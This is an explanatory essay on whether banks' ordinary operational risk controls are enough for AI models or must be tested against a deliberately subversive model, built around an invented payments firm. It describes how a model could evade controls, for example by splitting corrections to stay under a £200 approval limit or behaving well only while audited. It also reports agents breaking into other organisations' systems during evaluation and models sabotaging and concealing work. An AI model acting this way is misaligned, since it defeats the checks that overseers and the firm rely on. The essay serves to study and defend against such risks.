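# AI control research and the claim that ordinary operational risk controls are enough

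## How firms manage operational risk, and where AI models enter

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a clerk paying the wrong supplier, a server crashing on payday and a flood in a data centre. Banks and payment companies have managed this risk for decades with approvals, spending limits, log reviews, audits and plans for keeping services running. Many now apply the same measures to the AI models they use. AI control research, a young branch of AI safety, tests whether the safeguards around a model hold if the model deliberately tries to defeat them. People disagree about whether a firm with sound ordinary controls needs anything from that research.

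### What counts as an operational loss

The standard definition of operational risk comes from bank regulation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets out how much capital a bank must hold against operational losses (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets). It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, including fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If a bank loses customers because its chatbot embarrassed it, that does not count as an operational loss under this definition. The Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types.

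| Event type | What it covers | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Intentional fraud, theft or evasion of law or company policy, with at least one insider taking part | Unreported transactions, forgery, malicious destruction of assets |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or evasion of the law by a third party | Robbery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health and safety rules; discrimination | Injury claims, termination disputes |
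| Clients, products and business practices | Failing a duty to clients, or a flaw in a product | Privacy breaches, market manipulation, model errors |
| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and similar events | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interrupted business or failed systems | Hardware, software, telecoms and utility outages |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing, and trouble with counterparties or vendors | Data entry errors, model or system misoperation, outsourcing |

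The standard's list of loss types includes both internal fraud and system failure. Operational risk managers have never assumed that everyone inside the firm is honest, and one who hears that an AI model might misbehave can fairly answer that the framework already covers bad actors and broken machines. But it has no obvious category for something that is both. Internal fraud requires an "internal party", and the standard does not settle whether a supplier's model could be one. The "models" in the list's examples are almost certainly pricing and credit formulas, since the list goes back to the Basel rules of the early 2000s. A loss that an AI model caused on purpose would probably be classed as misoperation or a vendor problem, and the label matters because it affects which remedies people choose.

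The capital calculation is also backward-looking. It starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on its interest, fee and trading lines. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. An indicator of €35 billion gives €5.37 billion. The bank then multiplies this figure by a factor based on its own loss record. The factor is above one when fifteen times the bank's average annual loss over the past ten years exceeds the figure, which for this bank means average losses of more than about €358 million a year. National supervisors may instead fix the factor at one. A kind of loss that has never happened adds nothing to the average. This applies to any new risk, whether or not it involves AI, and is one reason firms do not rely on capital alone.

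### Controls, and the people who run them

An operational control is a measure a firm uses to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Preventive controls, such as approvals, spending limits and locked doors, act before the event. Detective controls reveal that something has gone wrong, as when an analyst reviews logs or an alert fires on an unusual transfer. Corrective controls limit or undo the damage, as when a firm reverses a ledger entry, revokes a password or restores a backup. How much a firm can rely on each kind depends on how reversible the action is. The next day's review is soon enough to catch a wrong ledger entry, but it is often too late for money sent to an account abroad, so the firm has to rely mainly on preventive controls for such transfers.

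Nearly every control system uses two rules. Under separation of duties, no single person can carry a risky transaction from start to finish, so the employee who adds a new supplier to the payment system cannot also approve the supplier's invoices. Fraud then requires two people, and the second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. Under least privilege, each person or program has only the access its task requires.

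Regulators have begun to apply both rules to AI agents, which are models that plan multi-step tasks and carry them out with tools. The most detailed list is in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Firms can choose among its suggestions, none of which is binding. For agents that execute transactions, the Board suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, no direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail. It also suggests that each agent have its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires, and that staff have a "kill switch", which can range from full shutdown to a gradual handover to people. The Board also wants firms to check on human reviewers by looking into cases where they approve whatever the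 agent recommends.

Most of this would be familiar to an auditor with no knowledge of language models. The testing is less familiar. Under the draft, staff try to push an agent outside its limits before and after it goes live, but the adversary in these tests is a person attacking the model, rather than the model itself.

Firms commonly divide responsibility for controls using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model and reissued a version on 8 July 2026 among its *Statements of Position*. Doug Mims of the accounting firm CRI summarises the roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026). The first line is management and operating staff, who own the risks and run the controls day to day. The second line is risk and other specialist functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal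 audit, which reports to the board and gives independent assurance that the other arrangements work. Internal auditors take no management decisions, because an auditor who had designed a control would be a poor judge of it. The Financial Stability Board applies the same principle to AI, recommending that the staff who monitor a system after launch are not those who built it.

### Planning for disruption

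Firms use business continuity planning to prepare for disruptions they fail to prevent. The aim is to keep essential services running, or to restore them within a set time, whatever the cause.

The first step is an impact analysis. The firm lists its services, traces what each one depends on (staff, software, data, suppliers) and estimates how the harm grows as an outage lengthens. The harm also depends on timing, so an hour without payroll software is much more serious on the 30th of the month, when salaries are due, than on the 10th.

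From this the firm sets two targets for each system. The recovery time objective is how soon the system must be working again. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the firm can accept losing, measured in time, so an objective of fifteen minutes means copying the data at least every fifteen minutes. UK regulators add an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption to an important service that a firm can allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. Because the tolerance applies to the whole service as customers experience it, a firm can meet every system's recovery targets and still breach the tolerance if several systems have to be restored one after another.

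Next, the firm needs a fallback, a way to deliver the service in the meantime. This may be a second site, an older program or people working by hand. Fallbacks become less reliable over time because staff forget the manual procedure or leave, and the older program stops matching the current data format.

Firms find this out through exercises, which range from a discussion around a table to switching off the real system. Regulators expect these exercises to use scenarios that are "severe but plausible". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI models able to find and exploit software flaws may change which scenarios meet that standard, by making faster and more widely shared disruption credible. According to the Financial Stability Board, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of firms and authorities, has already updated its scenario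 library. The 2026 edition adds a case in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit theft and fraud through them. The attacker in that case is an outsider using AI as a tool, not the firm's own model.

### Relying on a supplier's model

Few firms train their own large models. A developer trains a model and supplies it to others, and an integrator builds another company's model into its own products or operations. An integrator takes on third-party risk, the risk that a supplier's failure will harm its own business, and it remains answerable to its customers and regulators for such failures.

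Integrators manage that risk mostly through due diligence and contract terms. They investigate the developer before signing, secure rights to information and audit, and agree how either side can end the arrangement. For important uses, the Financial Stability Board expects an exit plan, which may mean a second supplier or the ability to run the service manually. Integrators often cannot see what data a model learned from or how the developer tested it. When they have too little of this information, the Board recommends compensating controls, such as extra testing before launch, starting with low-risk uses, and closer human review. If none of these brings the risk within the firm's risk appetite, the firm may decide not to use the model.

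Contracts do less to address firms' shared reliance on the same few developers. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), co-hosted a workshop on this problem in October 2025 with more than 50 experts from finance, government and universities. According to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, participants saw the reliance on a small number of AI and cloud providers as a possible single point of failure. They could each choose up to two actions that would most strengthen resilience; 52% chose legislation to regulate AI service providers, and only 27% chose moving models to alternative suppliers. OSFI points out that requiring firms to use a wider range of suppliers would not be a simple fix, because there are few suppliers and firms find it hard to switch. Participants generally agreed that the market should drive the choice of supplier.

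### When the model itself is the adversary

Nearly all of the practice described so far treats a model as something that breaks, errs or comes under attack. A misaligned model is different because it pursues goals its developer or user did not intend, which it can do openly, without evading any safeguard. Deliberate subversion is a narrower idea, meaning an action that a person or model chooses because it gets around a safeguard. For example, a clerk subverts an approval limit by splitting an invoice in two so that each half falls under it. Splitting the invoice by accident would be an error, although the ledger entries would look the same.

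Financial regulators have come close to this idea but have not fully adopted it. Participants at the Canadian workshop compared AI agents to a rogue trader. According to OSFI, a keynote speaker warned that AI systems may exploit loopholes in the objectives people set for them, and so evade controls and limits. The speaker added that existing rules that depend on intent are poorly suited to this problem.

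The Financial Stability Board changed its advice on AI agents between June and October 2026. Its draft advised firms to adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version dropped this advice and told firms instead to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The final version also asked for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a passage from it saying that an agent's behaviour can shift after launch if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If an agent is not much like an employee, a firm's long experience with dishonest employees is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, though it may still be the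 best evidence there is.

AI control researchers study whether a given set of safeguards would still prevent serious harm if the model were trying to subvert those safeguards, whether or not anyone believes it is. Because they cannot count on having a model that really is an adversary, they usually test with one they have told or trained to act like one. Skeptics answer that limits, logs and second signatures stop a harmful action whatever the motive.

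### An example: Millrace Payments

An invented company, Millrace Payments, can illustrate the disagreement. It handles about 300,000 card and bank payments a day for 20,000 shops, and pays each shop its takings every morning. It uses one developer's AI model for three jobs. In reconciliation, the model compares Millrace's ledger with the banks' records each night and corrects mismatches. In fraud review, it examines the 3,000 or so payments a day that a simple rule-based filter flags, and releases or holds them. In code maintenance, it repairs and updates the company's own software.

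| Job | Preventive controls | Detective controls | Corrective controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Model posts corrections up to £200; one finance employee approves larger ones, two above £10,000; model cannot create payments or change bank details | Finance staff check total balances against bank statements monthly, without the model | Staff reverse wrong entries |
| Fraud review | Model releases payments up to £1,000, within a daily ceiling of £400,000; analysts decide the rest | Analysts re-examine a random 5% of the model's decisions each day | Staff recall payments where the receiving bank agrees |
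| Code maintenance | Model proposes changes but cannot install them; one engineer approves each change, two if it touches permissions, logging or payouts | Automated tests; weekly review of installed changes | Engineers return to the previous version |

The model has a separate account for each job, which can access only that job's data. Its actions go into a log that none of the three accounts can alter, and the duty manager can disable all three within minutes. The operations teams are the first line of defense. A risk team of six sets the limits and reviews exceptions every month, and internal audit examines the whole arrangement every year and reports to the board.

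Millrace's impact analysis ranks the morning payout as its most important service, with an impact tolerance of one business day's delay. Millrace bases the rest of its continuity plan on that ranking and tolerance.

| Job | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud review | 4 hours | 15 minutes of decisions | 10 analysts and 20 trained customer-service staff, each clearing about 100 payments a day |
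| Reconciliation | 12 hours | 15 minutes of ledger entries | Older matching software, with finance staff handling what it cannot match |
| Code maintenance | 5 working days | No approved change lost | Engineers do urgent repairs by hand; other changes wait |

Millrace also has a contract with a second developer and expects to need 30 days to move all three jobs across. Twice a year it switches the model off for a full working day and runs on the fallbacks, and once a year it restores the ledger from a backup copy. The fallbacks have worked each time, though answers on the customer-service line were slow. Millrace has always run these exercises on the assumption that the model has stopped working, never on the suspicion that it had been altering records while appearing to work. That case would call for trusted recovery, which means restoring the service together with justified confidence in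 its data, identities and records.

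## The case that ordinary controls are enough

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument for the skeptic's side in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Although they call AI normal, they expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they expect people to stay in charge of it with methods that mostly exist already. They were writing about society as a whole and do not claim that any particular company's controls are good enough. Still, the essay contains most of the skeptic's reasons, though Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their minds about some of them.

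### Control between two extremes

Many AI safety researchers worry that growing capability will give a model power, and that this power will put it beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing, but want to limit how much power a capable model gets. People who doubt this is possible tend to work on alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals people intend.

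A firm largely decides how much power, in this sense, a model has. Millrace's fraud-review account can release £400,000 a day because Millrace chose that limit. A cleverer model using the same account could release no more unless it found a way around the limit, and the two sides disagree about whether it could.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat alignment and human approval of every action as opposite extremes. Relying on alignment alone leaves safety decisions to the model. If a person has to approve everything, the firm loses most of the benefit of automation, so either its reviewers start to approve whatever arrives or a competitor with looser controls takes its business. At Millrace, human review of all 3,000 payments flagged each day would occupy all 30 of its fraud analysts and trained customer-service workers at the pace its fallback plan assumes.

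Most of the controls they recommend fall in between. Auditors assess a system before launch and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring runs continuously and alerts a person only when the system departs from expected behaviour. Two of the controls come from safety engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default, and a circuit breaker halts operations once some measure crosses a set threshold. Markets added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The recommendations also include redundancy in critical components, least privilege, and actions that people can reverse. For example, a payment firm can hold each payment for an hour so that staff have time to cancel it.

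Many of these measures apply to actions regardless of motive, which makes them very attractive to skeptics. A £1,000 limit blocks a payment of £1,001 whether the model misread the case or was trying to help a thief, so the firm does not need to know the model's goals. This is less true of audits and monitoring, because a model that behaved well whenever people were checking could pass both.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's list goes beyond ordinary operational risk practice. It includes ideas from AI safety research, such as using one model to judge another's proposed actions, or having simpler and more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. Millrace has no such controls. A skeptic who cites the essay to defend limits, logs and second signatures is therefore citing an argument for a larger set of tools than most firms use.

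The argument that control is manageable also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI systems will not be much more capable than people with AI assistance. They add that it helps if models never become superhuman at persuasion. Human review is a much weaker safeguard than it appears on paper if the reviewer cannot follow what a model has done, or if the model can easily persuade them.

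### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor first consider where defences belong in the case of misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they see little hope of preventing phishing inside the model. They would rather strengthen mail filters, browsers and staff training, which also work against phishing emails written by people. These defences are "downstream" of the model, meaning they operate where its output would do damage.

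Supporters of ordinary controls argue that these controls also protect against misalignment. Whether a harmful transfer starts with a thief, a software bug or a misaligned model, it has to pass through the payment system, where the firm can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor list financial controls among the existing layers of protection.

They also argue that organisations would notice a badly misaligned model long before giving it an important job. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Firms tend to give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work.

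This argument is persuasive about clumsy misalignment but less so about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during trials and does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that defenders can inspect a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and layer several defences. An integrator such as Millrace can add its own layers, but it cannot inspect the internal workings of a model it rents from a developer.

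Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that people do not know whether the true risk is zero and research could tell them. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. That figure reflected what they had yet to measure about the asteroid's course, and further observations settled the matter. By contrast, an estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and further observation would probably not settle it.

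A speculative risk can turn out to be large, so uncertainty about it is a reason to do research as well as a reason to hold off on drastic precautions. Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats from AI are a valid worry and that he is glad people are studying them. Testing whether safeguards hold against a hostile model is one way to reduce the uncertainty.

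Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk, since there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a problem for skeptics as well as their opponents, because a skeptic cannot call the probability too small to matter if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by recommending resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from many kinds of shock.

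### Exceptions, and the revisions of 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that market discipline is little comfort when the company that fails is enormous. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and misbehaved, they write, the loss of data could be catastrophic. They answer that such concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident, and that policy should prevent it. They also warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit a flaw in that model across all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This second warning applies to more integrators, since many share a developer and most are far from controlling every consumer device.

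Another exception concerns incentives, which may be weak when harms are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish poor control, as it did with self-driving cars. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They contrast this with social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product and companies have had less reason to prevent them. An AI model's errors in a ledger could resemble either case. Millrace would notice a missed payout the same morning, but it might attribute small, scattered losses to ordinary fraud for years.

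In May 2026 the two authors published a second essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* They still preferred resilience to restrictions on AI companies, but they pointed out that attackers, unlike firms, can use a new capability without a slow process of adoption. They accepted that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. So even on a sympathetic reading, their case is stronger for a large bank than for a rural clinic. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

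Narayanan and Kapoor made their larger revision in September, after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In a newsletter post, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they wrote that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had also paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a developer is building and evaluating a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

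They think other parts of their view have held up. The misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and the agents were bad at hiding their traces. This fairly describes the known incidents, but it is weaker as evidence about models in general, since an agent that hid its traces well would not be in the sample.

Narayanan and Kapoor now take a position between the two camps on whether existing controls are enough. They agree with cybersecurity practitioners that OpenAI neglected protections that would have prevented the break-in. But they write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem", and that known methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in improving them. They would rather put additional money into control than into alignment. The practitioners they describe hold the fully skeptical view that control is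 largely solved and that the incidents were negligence.

### The European supervisors' statement

The closest thing to official support for the skeptic is *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, published on 31 July 2026 by the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets. It describes current EU rules as "a solid foundation" for dealing with risks from highly capable AI models, referring mainly to two laws. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, report and recover from incidents, and oversee suppliers. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that include transparency, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

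The ESAs were addressing the risk that attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than firms can repair them. They did not consider a model that works against the firm that deployed it, so their confidence in the rules does not extend to that case. Even for outside attacks, they want firms to do more. In an annex of suggestions, which adds no new requirements, they warn that annual penetration tests may be too infrequent and that many continuity plans assume only one system fails and may not be adequate when several fail at once. They also advise firms to keep backups isolated from the risks that threaten the main systems.

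The statement still gives a skeptic some support. The ESAs note that the European Central Bank (ECB) has pressed the chief executives of large banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that its supervisors had already found. Its supervisors evidently think that much of the danger comes from firms' failure to finish putting known measures in place. If so, a firm's next pound of spending on AI risk may do more good in patching and access reviews than in research on hostile models.

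### Operational risk practice already plans for adversaries

The skeptic's best argument starts with threat-led penetration testing, which regulators have large financial firms undergo. Skilled testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the firm. AI control researchers could object that operational risk management is built for accidents rather than for adversaries who look for gaps, but for these firms that objection is out of date.

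CBEST, the British version, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*. The Bank runs it with the country's two main financial regulators for firms whose failure could disrupt the wider system. A threat intelligence specialist works out which plausible attackers could severely harm the firm's important services, and a "red team" then imitates their attacks. The team targets the firm's live systems because a copy would lack the forgotten accounts and hastily chosen settings that accumulate in a real network.

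The EU's framework, TIBER-EU, follows the same pattern. DORA made such tests compulsory, at least every three years, for the financial firms that authorities select. The ECB oversees the tests for the largest banks, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that the ECB adopted TIBER-EU to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers how authorities choose firms, how testers work, and when a firm may use its own staff as testers. Under DORA's definition, reproduced by Springlex (2025), threat-led penetration testing is carried out on the firm's critical live production systems.

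In an EU test, the red team works for at least 12 weeks, according to the summary site DORA TLPT, and the firm's defenders do not know that the test is under way. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, so the defenders learn what they missed. The firm reports its findings to the authority, which issues a formal attestation. Firms must complete the first cycle by 17 January 2028, so the EU scheme has a much shorter record than the British one.

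The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 assessments. The most common simulated attackers included state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The red teams found outdated or inconsistently configured systems, weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with more access than their users needed. Some firms had tuned their monitoring poorly, or had not properly separated important systems from the rest of the network. Staff at some firms fell for tricks, including at helpdesks that did little to check who was calling.

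The Bank counted 469 successful tactics across the 2025 tests, or about 36 per assessment. It does not give the number of failed attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The count still shows that controls at some of the most closely supervised firms in Britain often fail when a capable person tries to defeat them. The skeptic can reply that the tests are meant to find such weaknesses, and that firms then repair them. Both points are right, and together they suggest that ordinary controls can be relied on only to the extent that a recent, serious test has shown they work.

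The skeptic can extend this practice to AI models without a theory of their goals. A model acts through an account, so testers can take over that account and see how much damage they can do. At Millrace, a red team with the reconciliation account would soon notice that the company caps the size of each correction at £200 but not the number of corrections in a night. A limit on the nightly total would close the gap, whether the threat was a hostile model, a thief with a stolen password or a bug that posted the same entry 5,000 times.

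This argument covers much of what worries AI control researchers, but it leaves two gaps. The attackers in these tests are people, and a model might be better than people at some ways of causing harm and worse at others. The tests also reach only a few firms. British regulators introduced a lighter scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 for a wider range of financial firms, but a hospital or retailer that builds a model into its operations may never have faced a red team.

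### A testable version of the claim

A skeptic who says ordinary controls are enough has to specify the controls, the failures they are meant to contain, and the cost before the claim can be tested. A reasonable version of the claim has two parts. The first is that, for a given use of a model, the controls a firm actually runs will keep the loss from anything the model does through its access, for whatever reason, within an amount the firm set in advance. The second is that further measures aimed at a hostile model would cost more than the losses they prevented.

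The words "actually runs" matter because of what the CBEST tests found. An access review written into a policy document but not carried out since spring does not count. The words "for whatever reason" make the claim strong. A skeptic could make the weaker claim that controls contain likely failures, but would then need evidence about which failures are likely. For Millrace, the first part of the claim covers at least five kinds of failure.

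| Failure | Ordinary controls at Millrace | Result that would count against the skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes mistakes | Limits, balance checks, automated tests | Large errors reach shops' payouts before staff catch them |
| An outsider manipulates the model | Separate accounts, daily ceiling, protected log | Testers posing as outsiders cause losses above the set amount |
| The model deliberately gets around a safeguard | The same limits, plus approvals and random checks | Controls that contained mistakes fail when a model is trying to cause a loss |
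| Models at many firms fail together | Trained staff, contract with a second developer | The second developer's model fails too, or staff cannot cover the 30 days a switch takes |
| The service keeps running on false records | Ledger backups | Staff cannot establish which records are right before shops suffer serious harm |

The second part of the claim is harder to test. Some of the costs are easy to estimate. Millrace's analysts re-examine 5% of the model's fraud decisions, which is at most 150 a day, or about one and a half people's work if a second look takes as long as a first. Checking 20% would take six people. But to know whether the extra staff were worth paying for, Millrace would need to know how likely the losses they might prevent are, and nobody has a well-grounded figure for deliberate subversion.

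Millrace can make some progress by calculating how likely a loss must be to justify the cost of preventing it. Suppose a measure costs £50,000 a year and would reliably prevent a £5 million loss. It pays for itself if the chance of that loss is above 1% a year. The skeptic and the control researcher then have to argue only about whether the chance is above or below 1%.

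## The case that controls must be tested against a model trying to defeat them

The 1% threshold assumes that Millrace's £50,000 measure would work. AI control researchers think firms often lack good grounds for assuming that a control would work, even one they have run for years, because they have mostly seen it deal with accidents. The researchers' core claim is that evidence that a control catches mistakes does not show that it would catch deliberate subversion.

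The £200 limit on Millrace's reconciliation account sends large corrections to a finance employee. Accidental mismatches in a ledger come in all sizes, so the limit may have caught the large ones without fail for years. A thief with the same account would post corrections of £199 to avoid review. Nobody could tell from the company's records of past errors whether the limit would stop a thief.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control group Redwood Research, argues in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025) that safety measures should hold up even if the model tries to subvert them. His reason is that future models may have dangerous abilities and may pursue harmful goals strategically. In a control study, a stand-in model plays the adversary and tries to defeat a particular set of safeguards. Researchers measure how often harm gets past the safeguards and how much useful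 work the safeguards prevent. The results show how well those safeguards work, but not whether a real model is hostile.

### The argument step by step

The case for adversarial testing has five premises.

1. The firm gives a model access that could cause a serious loss.
2. The firm cannot rule out that the model is misaligned.
3. A misaligned model may be capable enough to choose its actions with the firm's controls in mind.
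4. Mistakes happen without regard to the controls, whereas anyone subverting them looks for their weak points. Success against mistakes is therefore poor evidence of success against subversion.
5. A test against an adversary that looks for those weak points gives better evidence, at a cost the firm can justify.

If all five are true, a firm that relies on its controls to prevent a serious loss should test them against a model trying to defeat them. The argument shows only that the firm does not yet know whether the controls would fail.

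A skeptic can deny premise 1 if the model's access is kept small. If Millrace can absorb a loss of £400,000, the most its fraud-review account can release in a day, it has less reason to worry about the model's goals. It still has to know that the limit works, but a human red team could check that.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to weed out badly behaved systems in less important work, which is a reason to doubt premise 2. Supporters of adversarial testing reply that the premise does not require misalignment to be likely. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares dishonest staff at AI companies with models that secretly work against their developer. It tentatively puts the probability of deceptive alignment at 25%, compared with 80% for foreign governments trying to steal the technology. These are guesses, but 25% is far too high for a firm to treat as zero. According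 to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had hacked into other organisations during testing, which also makes the risk harder to dismiss outright.

Premise 3 is about capability. According to the same article, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophe but much less so about fraud, because a model that is nowhere near escaping human control could still notice a £200 limit.

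Premise 4 is the hardest to deny, though a skeptic can narrow it by pointing out that hard caps on payments work whatever the motive. The premise has more force for log reviews, alerts and approvals, because these depend on people noticing things, and an adversary can choose actions they are less likely to notice.

Premise 5 remains, and it is probably the easiest for the skeptic to dispute. Human red teams already supply some of the evidence, and a stand-in may not behave as a real misaligned model would. The cost of testing is also hard to justify without some idea of how likely the loss is, so a skeptic who concedes that misalignment is possible can still argue that it is too unlikely for testing to be worth the expense.

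### Treating models as insiders

One way to act on the argument is to extend organisations' insider-risk programmes to cover AI models, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends to the US government. An insider is anyone or anything with authorised access that could be used to harm the organisation. The memorandum comes mainly from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

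They reduce official US definitions of insider risk to two conditions. An insider has authorised access to information, systems, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. Models increasingly meet the first condition. The memorandum reports that models now run on classified military networks, and that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users.

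The second element of the definition covers unintentional harm, so Pistillo and colleagues do not have to settle whether a model can intend anything. This also makes the definition easy to meet, since a model that leaks a secret by mistake is an insider risk too. Ordinary controls are designed for mistakes, so the case for adversarial testing has to rest on their narrower point that models in experiments have sabotaged work and concealed what they did. They caution that models that do this in contrived tests will not necessarily do so in real use.

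They object that most, though not all, of the rules for existing programmes define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so models may fall outside them. A later update to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) insider threat guide, released in September 2026, fits this complaint. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* reports that the new AI material is about people using AI to manipulate or deceive. It does not assess AI's wider role in insider incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, a good programme under the guide works directly with at-risk individuals to deter them before they do harm. It is hard to see what that would mean for a model.

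Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make models a greater risk than people. That follows only if nothing else covers models, but other official guidance does. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice from the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of five countries, which includes "behavior risks" among the dangers of AI agents and recommends gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight. An organisation that followed this advice would have some protection even if its insider programme did not cover AI.

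The memorandum makes three recommendations:

1. Test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, to learn both what they could do with their access and what they tend to do.
2. Monitor them continuously, and promptly report and block attempts at harmful action.
3. Keep strengthening controls that would prevent harm even from a model that had evaded the testing and the monitoring.

Pistillo and colleagues also want agencies to define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and to keep checking its reliability rather than approve it once at purchase. Much of this would be familiar at Millrace, which already monitors its model and limits what it can do. The new step is to plan each layer of control on the assumption that the model has deliberately got past the others.

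### What personnel security can lend

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Martin and Mercer (2025) are more careful in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could harm it, and they say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". But they think the resemblance is only an analogy and that the underlying mechanisms are very different.

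Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures that an organisation takes before it trusts someone, measures it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. This structure carries over to AI fairly well. Before granting access, a firm can read the developer's documentation as a kind of CV and check the model's results on honesty tests. Afterwards, it can watch for unusual behaviour. Most known human insiders became threats after they joined, and Martin and Mercer warn that a model can also change once it is in use, because of new data, an upgrade or well-meant edits to its instructions. An integrator that checks a model only at purchase would miss these later changes.

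The individual checks carry over to models much less well. Employers verify identity, look up criminal records and ask about debts, but none of these checks has a direct equivalent for a model. Deterrence is a problem too. Employees may behave because they fear getting caught, but when Martin and Mercer apply deterrence to AI, they propose to deter outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model, not the model itself. It is also unclear who is accountable when a model causes harm.

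Martin and Mercer find that personnel security itself rests on limited evidence. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that a person will become an insider, and Martin and Mercer expect this to be harder with models. Skeptics who point to long experience with dishonest employees are therefore relying on practices that experts in the field consider immature. The same weakness counts against the proposal to extend insider programmes to AI.

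Martin and Mercer also doubt that today's models deceive in the human sense, and say apparent deceit may be a by-product of how a model predicts text. Premise 4 can still hold if they are right, because it requires only that a model select actions that get around a control, whatever is going on inside it.

### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

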